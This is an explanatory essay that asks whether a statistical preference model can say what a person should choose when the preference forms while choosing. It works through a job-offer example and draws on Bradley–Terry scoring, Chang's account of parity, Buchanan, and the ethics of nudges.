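# Can a preference model say what a person should choose when choosing forms the preference?

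## The question, the argument and what a preference model does

A preference model is a statistical model that scores options to estimate which one a person would prefer or choose. Online shops use such models to rank goods, and AI developers use them to train chatbots to give answers that people favour. Using these models assumes that the person has a preference to estimate. Psychologists and philosophers have doubted this for decades, at least for some choices. People facing an unfamiliar or finely balanced decision often seem to work out what they want while deciding, so part of the preference forms as they choose. If so, it is unclear what a model estimates when it picks out the option such a person "really" prefers, and whether the person should act on the result.

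Suppose Ana has two job offers. One pays well but has fixed hours and a demanding manager. The other pays less but lets her choose her own projects. She has read both contracts and talked to people at both firms, but still cannot decide, so she asks an advisory system which job to take. An advisory system is any system that helps a person choose, whether by ranking, recommending, explaining or asking questions. This one has learned from a record of her past choices.

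People already ask machines such questions. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In roughly 6% of them, users wanted to know what to do in their own lives, and 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions, often without noticing. The difficulty is easier to see in Ana's system because it computes an explicit score for each job, which a chatbot answering in prose need not do.

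### From past choices to a number

The system gives each option a score, u, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe as the predominant approach:

P(Ana chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Let A be the well-paid post and B the freer one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred, a gap of 0.5 in A's favor gives 0.62, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. A score on its own therefore does not measure how satisfied Ana would be in a job.

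The scores come from Ana's record. Suppose the model describes jobs only by pay and freedom, and that one post is a unit ahead on pay and the other a unit ahead on freedom. Training finds the weights on pay and freedom that make Ana's recorded choices as probable as possible. If the weights are 1.7 for pay and 1.2 for freedom, the well-paid post scores 0.5 higher and the system gives it a probability of 0.62. Now suppose that Ana comes to care more about freedom while thinking the offers over, so that 2.2 would be a better weight for it. The well-paid post then scores 0.5 lower and its probability falls to 0.38, though neither job has changed. Her record is a good guide only if her old weights still apply when she makes the new decision.

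Statisticians who study this method normally assume that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues asked what the method recovers when there are no true scores. They found that training produces the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest, on average, to the person's real choice frequencies, with more weight on pairs that come up often. The method therefore returns scores whether or not true scores exist. For example, a person might pick job A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three, with each pair coming up equally often. No set of scores can reproduce those frequencies, and the best fit gives all three jobs the same score and every pair a probability of 0.5. So the system's scores for Ana's offers are not evidence that she ranks them.

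The 0.62 could reflect uncertainty about a settled preference, one that Ana already has and that stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. In that case, she prefers one of the jobs, but the model's evidence about which one is limited, and better evidence should move the number towards 0 or 1.

The 0.62 could also be the probability that Ana, who will sign one contract by Friday, will sign the well-paid one. Anyone can test such a prediction by collecting the cases in which the system returned 0.62 and checking whether about 62% of the people took the option. This test works equally well whether or not those people had a preference beforehand.

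The 0.62 could instead be an average over preferences Ana does not yet have. If her week of deliberation ran many times from the same start, with different friends phoning and different worries coming to mind first, she would end up preferring the well-paid post in 62% of the runs and the freer one in the rest. A longer record of her past might make the 62% more exact, but it would not reveal which preference she has now, because she has neither.

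Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same difficulty about the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts can often fairly be called a weak preference, but the same figure can come from a person with no attitude on the matter, or from the wording and order of the options. They propose asking again later, rewording the question and shuffling the order. A system with only one record of each of Ana's choices has not run any of these checks.

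### Settled, discovered and constructed preferences

The psychologist Paul Slovic begins *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used the joke to distinguish three views of preference. In the first, people perceive their values imperfectly, as they do their body temperature. In the second, they know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third, in which people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

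A discovered preference existed before the choice, and the person learns of it through experience or reflection. The economist Charles Plott thought this was the normal case. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Plott's hypothesis that people have coherent preferences, which biases obscure in unfamiliar tasks and which practice and incentives bring out. Ana might learn after a month in the freer post that she hates unstructured days and would have hated them all along. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on defining human preferences* makes a similar claim about choosing between city and country life, that most people who tried both would find a clear winner and that the result would not depend much on the path they took. A discovered preference should be the same whichever reasonable route Ana takes to it, but a constructed preference, which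 she forms while answering, deliberating or choosing, may depend on the route even if she makes no mistake.

Constructing a preference is easily confused with discovering one. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) urge developers to build shopping assistants that help people construct preferences. But the shoppers in their formal model discover preferences, because each has a hidden target item from the start and conversation only makes the shopper aware of more of its features.

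The word "constructed" can mean merely that a preference changes with context. *Values and preferences* (Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, 2011) says that preferences are always constructed in that sense. The argument about Ana requires a stronger sense, because her answers could shift with the wording of the question even if she had a firm preference that the wording obscured.

The argument works only if Ana's preferences are incomplete. Decision theorists call preferences complete when, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning that she wants both equally. Ana may have neither attitude towards this pair. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that a person who then settles on an order acquires a new preference. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, and on that view it is a real question whether Ana is in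 such a state before Friday. Many economists instead use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern in behaviour, and a choice that Ana makes only once provides little evidence of a pattern.

### The argument

Ana's question also mixes a forecast, which is a claim about what a person will choose, with a recommendation, which is a claim about what the person should choose. The 0.62 is at most a forecast. To recommend the well-paid post, the system needs a further rule, such as "recommend whatever the person is most likely to pick", and it can't get that rule from Ana's record. She may have accepted overtime because she wanted the money or because she found it hard to refuse a manager. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody can learn from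 behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally the person acts.

The case against the recommendation runs as follows.

1. Which job Ana should choose depends on which job she prefers.
2. On this matter she forms part of her preference by choosing.
3. So before she chooses there is no complete fact about which job she prefers, and none about which she should choose.
4. A guess is correct only if it matches a fact.
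5. So a guess, made before the choice, about which job Ana should choose is ill-defined.
6. If Ana acts on the guess, this helps to make the preference that the guess was supposed to report.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, and step 6 is a separate causal claim. The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher Ruth Chang have each argued that some choices have no right answer in advance. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) quotes Chang as wanting a machine that meets such a choice to "halt its processing and await human input".

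The argument is narrower than it may appear. Ana forms only part of her preference by choosing, and the part she already has may be enough for the system to advise her. If she had a third offer with worse pay and less freedom than either of the others, and nothing else in its favour, she would rank it last without deliberating, and the system could correctly advise her to decline it. Step 3 therefore follows only for pairs that her existing preferences leave unranked. Premise 1 also has limits. If the well-paid firm were about to go bankrupt, that might settle what Ana should do even if her preferences were unformed. The argument does not apply at all to a plain forecast of her choice, because her signature on Friday will show whether the forecast was correct.

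A defender of recommendations can also accept premise 2 but deny that a recommendation is a guess. When a friend tells Ana to take the freer job, the friend may be proposing something for her to try rather than guessing at a hidden fact about her. A proposal can be wise or foolish, but the lack of a fact for it to match does not make it false. This seems the most promising reply, though it does not defend a system that presents its output as what Ana really wants.

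The closest published argument to this one is in Ji (2026), *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. One of Ji's examples is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Ji accepts that estimates of employability or admission can be useful, but warns that a score can "recast radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty" and make a future look more settled than it is. Ji asks for "existential honesty" about what prediction can settle. Much of Ji's argument rests on what people cannot know or value until they have lived through a change. Step 3 makes the stronger claim that there is not yet anything to know, so a reader could accept most of Ji's paper and still reject Step 3.

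### Two words that need care

"Ill-defined" in step 5 could mean that the answer is indeterminate or only that it is unknown. The argument's claim is that it is indeterminate, in which case no amount of data about Ana's past will help. If the answer is only unknown, "ill-defined" is too strong a word and the remedy is more data.

It might also mean that the answer depends on the advice. Suppose Ana would come to prefer whichever job the system named. There would then be a fact about what she would want after each recommendation, but no single preference for the system to predict. Either recommendation would be self-confirming, meaning that she would come to agree with it because it was given. If she instead came to reject whichever job the system named, both recommendations would be wrong. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes the same pattern in other settings. A forecast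 that someone is at high risk of unemployment can help cause that unemployment, while a forecast that a patient is at low risk from pneumonia can mislead the staff who decide on treatment and so make itself false. The paper concludes that "accurate" becomes ambiguous in such cases. Advice can have this effect even on preferences that are already formed. Ana could have a settled preference for the freer job that the system's advice then changes, so step 6 can hold even where premise 2 fails.

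"Legitimate" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a recommendation is accurate, or that whoever gives it has the standing to tell someone what they should do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) denies that accuracy confers standing. It would presume that automated decisions based on predictions about people are illegitimate until the developer shows how the system avoids a list of recurring flaws. That paper is about decisions made about people, whereas Ana asked for advice and can ignore it, which surely gives her system a better claim to standing. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) ties standing to proper procedure, responsiveness to the people affected and answerability, and gives the example of clinical advice that is statistically sound but that the patient can neither understand nor contest. An old friend of Ana's might predict her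 choices badly and still have standing to advise her, while an advertiser with an excellent model of her would not. So someone could accept that no recommendation to Ana can be accurate and still hold that some are legitimate in the second sense.

### What evidence could settle

Premises 1 and 4 need philosophical argument about which of Ana's preferences count and what a recommendation claims, because no experiment can test them. Premise 2 is a psychological claim, and the most direct studies of it measure what people want before, during and after a choice. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) found that students' ratings of the features of two job offers shifted to favour the offer they were about to pick. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), the same researchers and Bleicher found that this shift disappeared within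 15 minutes. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses Itamar Simonson's objection that researchers have overstated how far preferences are constructed, and that many of the demonstrations may reflect the research methods and people's difficulty in judging absolute values.

Step 3 needs both kinds of support, because an experiment can show that a person's answers vary without showing that she has no underlying preference. It would be a telling sign that she has none if she saw that two of her answers conflicted and could not say which was really hers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in emails that Sugden published, reported that people were "dumbfounded" in this way by a problem that described the same outcomes once as lives saved and once as lives lost. He concluded that on some problems the "true self" has no answer, though he described these observations as informal. The natural test of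 step 6 is to assign recommendations at random and compare what people want afterwards.

Success at prediction does not settle whether premise 2 is true. Even if a model could forecast Ana's choice a week ahead with 99% accuracy, she might not have a preference yet, because the process by which she forms it might itself be predictable. If someone always sides with the last friend she talks to, anyone who knows on Monday which friend she is meeting on Thursday can easily predict her choice, even though she may not yet have a preference.

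## Philosophical arguments that there is no right answer before the choice

Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), argued that people form their wants as they choose, so even an all-knowing observer could not work out the result beforehand. Ruth Chang claims that in some choices neither option is better until the chooser commits herself to one. Her claim is about what is true before a choice, while Buchanan's is about what anyone could know before it, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

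### The omniscient designer

Buchanan was replying to an essay by Norman Barry, who wrote that the patterns of a market look like the work of an omniscient mind. Economists often describe markets in a similar way. They represent each person's wants by a utility function, which gives every option a number so that the person always chooses the available option with the highest number. A designer who knew everyone's utility function and budget could calculate what each person would end up with in the market and hand out the goods directly. On this account, markets are useful only because no real designer has this information.

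Buchanan objected that in this story people have complete utility functions before they trade, which would mean nobody ever makes a genuine choice. He accepted that an economist can look back over a person's decisions and find a function that the person acted "as if" maximising, but he thought that the act of choosing generates this function.

1. People's "as if" functions come into being as they choose.
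2. Until they enter the process, people do not know what they will choose.
3. So it is logically impossible for an omniscient designer to know, unless people lack free will.

In Ana's case, the system's weights on pay and freedom are a function of this kind. Buchanan could accept them as a summary of her past choices and still deny that anyone can learn from them what she will do with the two offers.

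The step from 2 to 3 does not work as it stands, because other people often know things about us that we don't. Ana's sister may be sure on Monday which job Ana will take while Ana is still undecided. Adding that the function does not exist yet does not fix the step. A chess program has no next move until its calculation ends, but anyone with a copy of the program and a faster computer can find out the move sooner.

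Buchanan's argument requires that nothing about Ana and her surroundings on Monday fixes what she will do on Friday. Some philosophers think free will requires this too. Others, known as compatibilists, think a choice is free if it comes from the person's own reasoning and wishes, even if earlier causes made it inevitable. If they are right, the designer could know Ana's choice beforehand and she would still make it freely. Even if her choice is undetermined, the designer might know how likely each outcome is, which is all a preference model is meant to estimate.

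A weaker claim may still be true. Perhaps the only way to find out exactly what Ana will want is to run through her whole week of deliberation in full detail. The designer would then have to reproduce the process to predict its result. This would preserve much of what Buchanan wanted to say about markets without any assumption about free will, but people could still make rough forecasts that are usually right.

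### What a perfect forecast would leave open

If a system correctly forecast every choice like Ana's a week ahead, that would refute the claim that nobody could know in advance. But its forecast would still not be a recommendation. Ana might take the freer job only because she is afraid of disappointing a friend, and the forecast would be accurate even if her choice was bad.

Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, a tribute to a fellow economist, treats as central Buchanan's claim in a 1979 essay that a person "wants liberty to become the man he wants to become". On this reading, freedom of choice matters because people express their autonomy by choosing, and not only because it helps them get what they already wanted. Rizzo applies the idea to medical consent. Patients who are weighing treatments or writing a living will often have no prior preference, yet their consent still matters because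 they work out what they can endorse while giving it, so a doctor would have to ask even if she could predict the answer perfectly.

That part of Buchanan's position seems sound whether or not anyone can predict choices. It counts against a designer who assigns Ana a job, but not obviously against an adviser who leaves the decision to her. Rizzo, if anything, worries too little about outside influence. He says that a frame (the way someone presents a choice) influences people's decisions only if they accept it, but people can hardly reject a frame they haven't noticed.

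Buchanan also overstated how widely his argument applies. He held that people do not maximise anything that stays stable beyond the moment of analysis, but if Ana has turned down night work for ten years, she surely has a settled preference about it. Rizzo grants that fixed preferences may be a good enough assumption for repetitive or familiar choices. Buchanan offers no way to tell those choices from those in which the person has no prior preference.

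### The small-improvement test

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) counts a choice as hard when one option is better in some respects, the other is better in other respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. For Ana, this means comparing the two offers as jobs for her, taking everything that matters into account.

1. Ana judges that the well-paid job is neither better nor worse for her than the freer one.
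2. The well-paid firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. The new offer is better than the old one.
3. Ana judges that the new offer is still not better than the freer job.
4. If the two original jobs had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other. So they were not equally good.
5. So the well-paid job was not better than the freer job, not worse, and not equally good.

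If $1,000 is too little for Ana to care about, the firm can raise its offer until it is clearly better than the old one. The test works as long as some noticeable raise still leaves her undecided.

A preference model that gives each job a single score cannot reproduce this pattern. Suppose the model gives Ana's two offers equal scores, its weight on pay is 1.7, and the raise increases pay by a tenth of a unit. The raise then adds 0.17 to the well-paid job's score and lifts the probability that she takes it from 0.5 to 0.54. If Ana remains evenly split after the raise, the model can fit her choices between the two firms only if the raise adds nothing to the score. But she would always take the well-paid job with the raise over the same job without it.

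Philosophers had usually assumed that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang adds a fourth relation, parity. She treats the difference in value between two options as something that can have a size and a direction. If one job is better, the difference has both. If the jobs are equally good, it has neither. If they are on a par, it has a size but no direction, because the jobs are good in very different ways but similar in value overall. This explains how the freer job can be on a par with both the original offer and the improved one, although the improved offer is better than the original.

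Chang denies that options like Ana's two jobs are incomparable, because she thinks that people choose rationally in such cases and could not do so if the options stood in no relation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out another of her arguments, which carries over to Ana. If the salary of the well-paid job falls by $100 at a time, that job eventually becomes plainly worse than the freer one, and the two are then comparable. A cut of $100 can't turn two incomparable jobs into comparable ones, so they must have been comparable from the start. This reasoning resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, which is a reason to be wary of it. The distinction between being on a par and being incomparable matters little for Ana, because neither job is better in either case.

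Parity is a relation between the jobs, though, not a state of Ana's mind. She could firmly prefer the freer job while the two remained on a par, so Chang's account doesn't show that she lacks a preference. It supports the conclusion that there is no fact about which job she should choose, without relying on a claim about when preferences form.

### Commitment, coin tosses and drifting

Chang thinks that someone in Ana's position can do more than pick a job at random. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options or from what would satisfy the person's desires, from will-based reasons, which come from the person's own act of commitment. Will-based reasons can bear on the choice when the given reasons are on a par. If Ana commits to the freedom to choose her own projects, she gains a new reason to take the freer job, and she may then have most reason to take it. Someone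 else with the same two offers could commit to financial security and have most reason to take the other job.

Chang compares this kind of commitment to what people do when they commit to a spouse or a cause, whose needs then give them reasons to act. It differs from a promise because Ana can make it without telling anyone and can withdraw it a minute later.

Chang argues only briefly that people have this power. She says that committing involves willing something to be a reason, which is more than believing, wanting or intending something. A person who wills this presupposes that it can work, just as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that the word will then have that meaning. Chang also finds it implausible that the act merely triggers a reason that some outside principle already provided.

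The comparison with stipulation seems the weakest part, because a practice can presuppose a power that does not exist, as casting spells does. A sceptic could say that Ana simply comes to care more about freedom, and that this new desire changes which job suits her. The difference matters little to an adviser, because whether Ana creates a reason or acquires a desire, what decides her choice does not yet exist when she asks her question.

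Chang thinks that tossing a coin is fine when two options are equally good but irrational when they are on a par. In a later book chapter, *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that it is "never intrinsically permissible" to settle a hard choice this way. "Intrinsically" means based on how the options relate to each other, so Ana might still have an outside reason to toss a coin, such as saving time. The toss would pick a job for her without her putting herself behind anything about that job.

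A preference model's verdict has the same limitation. The system might give Ana information she had missed, such as that the freer firm has a poor pension. That would be evidence about her given reasons and could show that the jobs were never on a par. But a higher score alone adds nothing to a job's merits, and producing the score is not an act of Ana's. Even a correct forecast that she will commit to freedom does not give her the reason in advance. Chang still welcomes help from machines with such decisions, and imagines a career app that reports how often people with a similar psychological profile have succeeded in law and in graphic design.

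Ana could also take a job without standing behind anything about it, for example because it is the safest option or would please her parents. Chang calls this drifting, and writes that "Law schools are populated with drifters." She considers drifting rational, because the drifter does not act against her given reasons. So on Chang's view, if Ana takes a job just because the system recommends it, she drifts rationally but passes up a chance to decide what kind of person to be.

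This is hard to reconcile with what Chang says about coins. Neither someone who takes a job because a coin landed heads nor someone who takes it because that was easiest has endorsed the job's merits, but Chang objects only to the coin. She could reply that tossing a coin treats the jobs as equally good, but a person might toss one only because she has to decide by Friday. The more defensible claim is that neither a coin nor a model can commit to a job for Ana.

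Commitment might also protect Ana from a series of bad swaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem using careers in law and music. Suppose Ana has the improved offer and swaps it for the freer job, which is not worse. Later she swaps the freer job for the well-paid one at its original salary, which is also not worse. She has given up $1,000 a year for nothing, though each swap looked reasonable on its own. If she had committed to freedom at the first swap, she would have had a reason to refuse the second. An advisory system that treated each request separately could approve both swaps.

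### Ignorance, vagueness and permissible rankings

Philosophers who do not accept parity have other explanations of why the raise does not settle which job is better. The simplest is ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Forrester as an example. On this view, one job is better for Ana, or the two are exactly equal, but she cannot tell which. Suppose she thinks the freer job might be worth anything from $20,000 a year less to $20,000 a year more than the well-paid one, with every amount equally likely. The chance that the well-paid job is better is then 50%, and a $1,000 raise increases it only to 52.5%, so she would still say that she did not know which was better.

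Chang replies that some choices are hard even when the chooser has all the information. Someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her, and she may find that neither does, even after somebody adds whipped cream to the pie. This is persuasive for desserts, but less so for a job whose effects on Ana will take years to appear. Chang answers that people can be certain enough for practical purposes without knowledge, but the more is at stake, the more certain Ana would have to be.

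The ignorance view faces a better objection. If Ana were merely uncertain and the jobs looked equally promising, a $1,000 raise to one offer should decide the matter, because that offer would be the better bet. Many people in her position would find it strange to choose a career on that basis. This is some evidence that ignorance is not the whole explanation, although people may just be bad at acting on small differences.

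A rival explanation is vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others there is no definite answer, even if we count their hairs. John Broome and others think that "better" has borderline cases too. On their view, one of Ana's jobs is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which of these relations holds. This explanation is economical, since everyone already accepts that many words are vague. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out cases in which neither option is better and they are not equal, but critics have found several counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on.

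Chang objects mainly that the vagueness view makes hard choices too easy. If the only trouble were a vague word, Ana could settle the choice by sharpening the word either way, as an official might set a cut-off for "tall". But Chang assumes here that settling such a choice arbitrarily would be a mistake, and that assumption fits badly with her tolerance of drifting.

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop a third alternative, in which several rankings of the same options can be permissible. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the permissible rankings disagree, neither option is better and they are not equally good. Permissible rankings usually disagree because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh the relevant considerations.

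In Ana's case, the well-paid job is one unit ahead on pay and the freer job is one unit ahead on freedom. Suppose the weight on pay stays at 1.7 and any of eleven weights on freedom, from 1.2 to 2.2 in steps of 0.1, would be reasonable for her. Five of them put the well-paid job first, five put the freer job first, and the weight of 1.7 ties them. If the well-paid job's pay rises by a tenth of a unit, the new offer beats the old one on all eleven weightings but beats the freer job on only seven. So the jobs pass the small-improvement test without any new relation or any ignorance on Ana's part. If the well-paid job's lead in pay grew to 1.3 units, it would win on all eleven and would simply be better.

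The account also allows for degrees. If nearly all permissible rankings favour one job, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it "almost better". An adviser might be tempted to treat that as good enough, but they show that the relation can lead people astray. Suppose there are four jobs and three permissible rankings, from best to worst:

- job 3, job 2, job 1, job 4
- job 2, job 1, job 4, job 3
- job 1, job 4, job 3, job 2

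Two of the three rankings favour job 2 over job 1, two favour job 3 over job 2, and two favour job 4 over job 3. A system that recommended each move favoured by a majority would take Ana from job 1 to job 4, although all three rankings put job 4 below job 1. Larger majorities do not prevent this, because with eleven jobs, nine of ten rankings can favour each move even though all ten put the last job below the first.

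### What the best guess would be a guess about

Suppose the system recommends that Ana take the well-paid job, and her case passes the small-improvement test. How we should interpret this guess depends on why her case passes.

| Explanation | Is one job better for Ana? | "You should take the well-paid job" | Would more data about Ana help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, unless they are exactly equal | Has a definite answer that nobody may know | Yes |
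| Vagueness | It is indeterminate | Neither true nor false | No |
| Several permissible rankings | No | False, though she may take it | Only to predict which ranking she will adopt |
| Parity | No | False unless she commits to something about that job | Only to predict what she will commit to |

Of these explanations, only vagueness supports the conclusion of the argument about Ana, that a guess made before the choice is ill-defined. If the jobs are on a par, or if reasonable rankings of them disagree, the question of which is better has a correct answer, "neither", and a system that names a winner is wrong. If the explanation is ignorance, the argument fails, because there was already a fact to guess before the choice.

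Most of these views still allow a more modest recommendation. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. By that standard, the system could truthfully tell Ana that she could reasonably take the well-paid job, provided it said the same of the freer one.

We can't tell from the system's 0.62 which row of the table applies. The figure is based on Ana's past choices, which don't show which other ways of weighing pay and freedom would have been reasonable. So we can't read it, for instance, as the share of permissible rankings that favour the well-paid job.

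### Is there a hard limit on AI?

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a much stronger conclusion from Chang's work, that AI cannot resolve hard choices. He argues that every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal, so no objective function can represent them.

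Goodman raises this objection against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known proposal that machines should learn what people value by observing their choices. He says a rational person's preferences may be underdetermined until she chooses, so there may be no complete set of preferences for the machine to learn. This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's point about normative assumptions.

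He is right that one score per job cannot represent parity, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot represent it. The number that a learning system minimises in training usually measures the system's errors, not the value of the options. Developers could therefore train a system to label pairs of jobs "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par", and score its mistakes with a single number. They could also use many sets of weights instead of one, as in the example of the eleven weightings.

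Goodman also appeals to experiments in which people's preferences change with the method of asking. Rizzo describes a classic experiment with two bets, an 8% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $10, which both have an expected value of $8. People tend to put a higher price on the chance of $100, but choose the chance of $10 when they have to take one. Goodman calls inconsistency "a mark of agency". That description is too generous here, because the participants have not committed themselves to anything and may not know that their answers conflict. The experiment is evidence that preferences are unstable, but it does not show that people create reasons by choosing.

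His main example is fairness in hiring. Researchers have proved that several attractive mathematical definitions of fairness generally cannot all be satisfied at once, so whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to pick one. Goodman thinks that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one of them. Handing such a choice to AI, he writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". But one of two incompatible definitions could still be better than the other, so Goodman would need a further argument to show that neither is. He may still be right that people should make this decision, but for a different reason, which is that somebody has to be accountable for it.

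In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang agrees that hard choices are a problem for AI but thinks that Goodman and Chang have misdescribed it. Wang objects that they do not say clearly which kind of AI they mean and do not discuss large language models, which can already tell a user that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang also objects that they do not explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on older software that does not. Finally, Wang argues that they base their case on a theory of reasons, although machines do not respond to reasons, and that they offer nothing constructive.

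The complaint about language models is the most damaging to a general "hard limit", though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT appeared. The complaint about reasons matters less for an adviser, because the reasons at issue are Ana's, not the machine's. The last complaint is unfair to Chang, whose chapter sketches a design in which the machine recognises hard choices and brings in a human. Wang also rejects Chang's rule against coin tosses. He sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, even though that choice can be hard in the relevant sense.

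Wang separates recognising a hard choice from resolving it. A system that adds up weighted scores will always find a winner or a tie. A system that lists every option not beaten on all counts will keep both of Ana's jobs, but it would also keep a job that paid one dollar more than the rest and was awful in every other way. A probability near 0.5 doesn't identify a hard choice either, since it could also come from poor data or from two equally good options. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, a person has to form a preference by deliberating, and Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its aims as people do.

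That second difficulty concerns machines that make decisions themselves, and Wang sets aside systems that only advise. If Ana's system only advises her, she can resolve the choice herself. The system has to recognise that she faces a choice of this kind, and her past choices are poor evidence of that. If she once chose a freer job over a better-paid one, she may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while thinking it over. As Wang points out, choice data alone can't distinguish these cases.

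## Which of a person's preferences should advice be judged by?

Since Ana's record can't show whether she already prefers one of the jobs, her system might instead give the advice it predicts she will be glad to have followed. But advice can change what a person prefers. If the system persuades Ana to take the freer job and she comes to love it, the advice was good by her new preferences but may have been bad by her old ones. Anyone judging the advice has to decide which preferences count.

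Economists and philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option, without removing any options or much altering what they cost. Listing the healthy dishes first on a menu is a nudge, and putting one job at the top of Ana's screen works in much the same way. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), where they wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase doesn't specify whether people should judge before or after the nudge, or whether to accept their judgement if they are making a mistake.

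### Before the advice or after it

The preferences a person has beforehand are a good standard when he knows what he wants. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted to do.

Judging advice by the preferences a person had beforehand gives odd results when the advice teaches them something. Sunstein's Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings persuade him that it is too dangerous. By his earlier preferences, the warnings took away something he enjoyed. They also seem to have served a preference he already had, since he always wanted to stay alive, but defending them this way means judging the advice by some of his earlier preferences and ignoring others. And the standard gives no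 answer for someone who had no preference beforehand.

Judging advice by the preferences that follow it avoids these difficulties, but advice can then succeed too easily, by changing what the person wants. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) imagines that he prefers to remain childless but expects that, if he adopted, he would love the child so much that he would prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew thinks this would not make the nudge legitimate, because it pushed him towards a life he did not want and then changed what he wanted.

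He also describes a harsher case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child, would not swap it for the one she might have had, and will be glad she conceived when she did. Her later gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

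Fabian and Dold object in *Agentic preferences* (2022) that relying on later approval could also hide a nudge that distorts people's judgement. They cite a proposal by Kallbekken and Sælen that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes diners take too much food. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But other researchers think people take a plate's size as a sign of how much it is normal to eat. If so, smaller plates may replace one influence with another, and customers' satisfaction would not reveal this.

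### Thomas and the operation

Sunstein sorts nudges into three categories. In the first, people already have clear preferences, and the nudge helps them satisfy those preferences, as the text messages help Luke. In the second, people have a self-control problem and know it. Ted, for example, wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to stop. Sunstein thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" works well in both categories, because Luke and Ted approve of their nudges both before and after receiving them.

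The third category contains people who would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or whose preferences the nudge itself produces. Thomas has a serious illness and is unsure whether to have an operation that carries both benefits and risks. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he could lose if he does not, and Thomas agrees. If the doctor had advised against it, stressing how much he could lose by having it, Thomas would have agreed with that too, so either recommendation would be self-confirming. Sunstein gives a similar example in which Mary would be equally happy with whichever health plan her employer made the default, whether cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive.

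Sunstein concedes that asking Thomas whether he is better off does not determine which advice the doctor should give. In such cases, he writes, "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning that someone has to ask what would actually be good for Thomas. But he maintains that people's own judgements still rule some answers out. In another of his examples, Gretchen usually eats high-calorie lunches but switches to salad when her employer rearranges the cafeteria. If she disliked the salad, the rearrangement would fail the test of her own judgement.

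This limit is useful because it would stop Ana's system from steering her into the third offer, which has worse pay and less freedom, and which she would regret taking however the system presented it. But the limit is only as strong as people's resistance to persuasion. If an adviser could make Ana content with anything, the limit would allow it to recommend anything. Sunstein acknowledges this problem and cites the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother.

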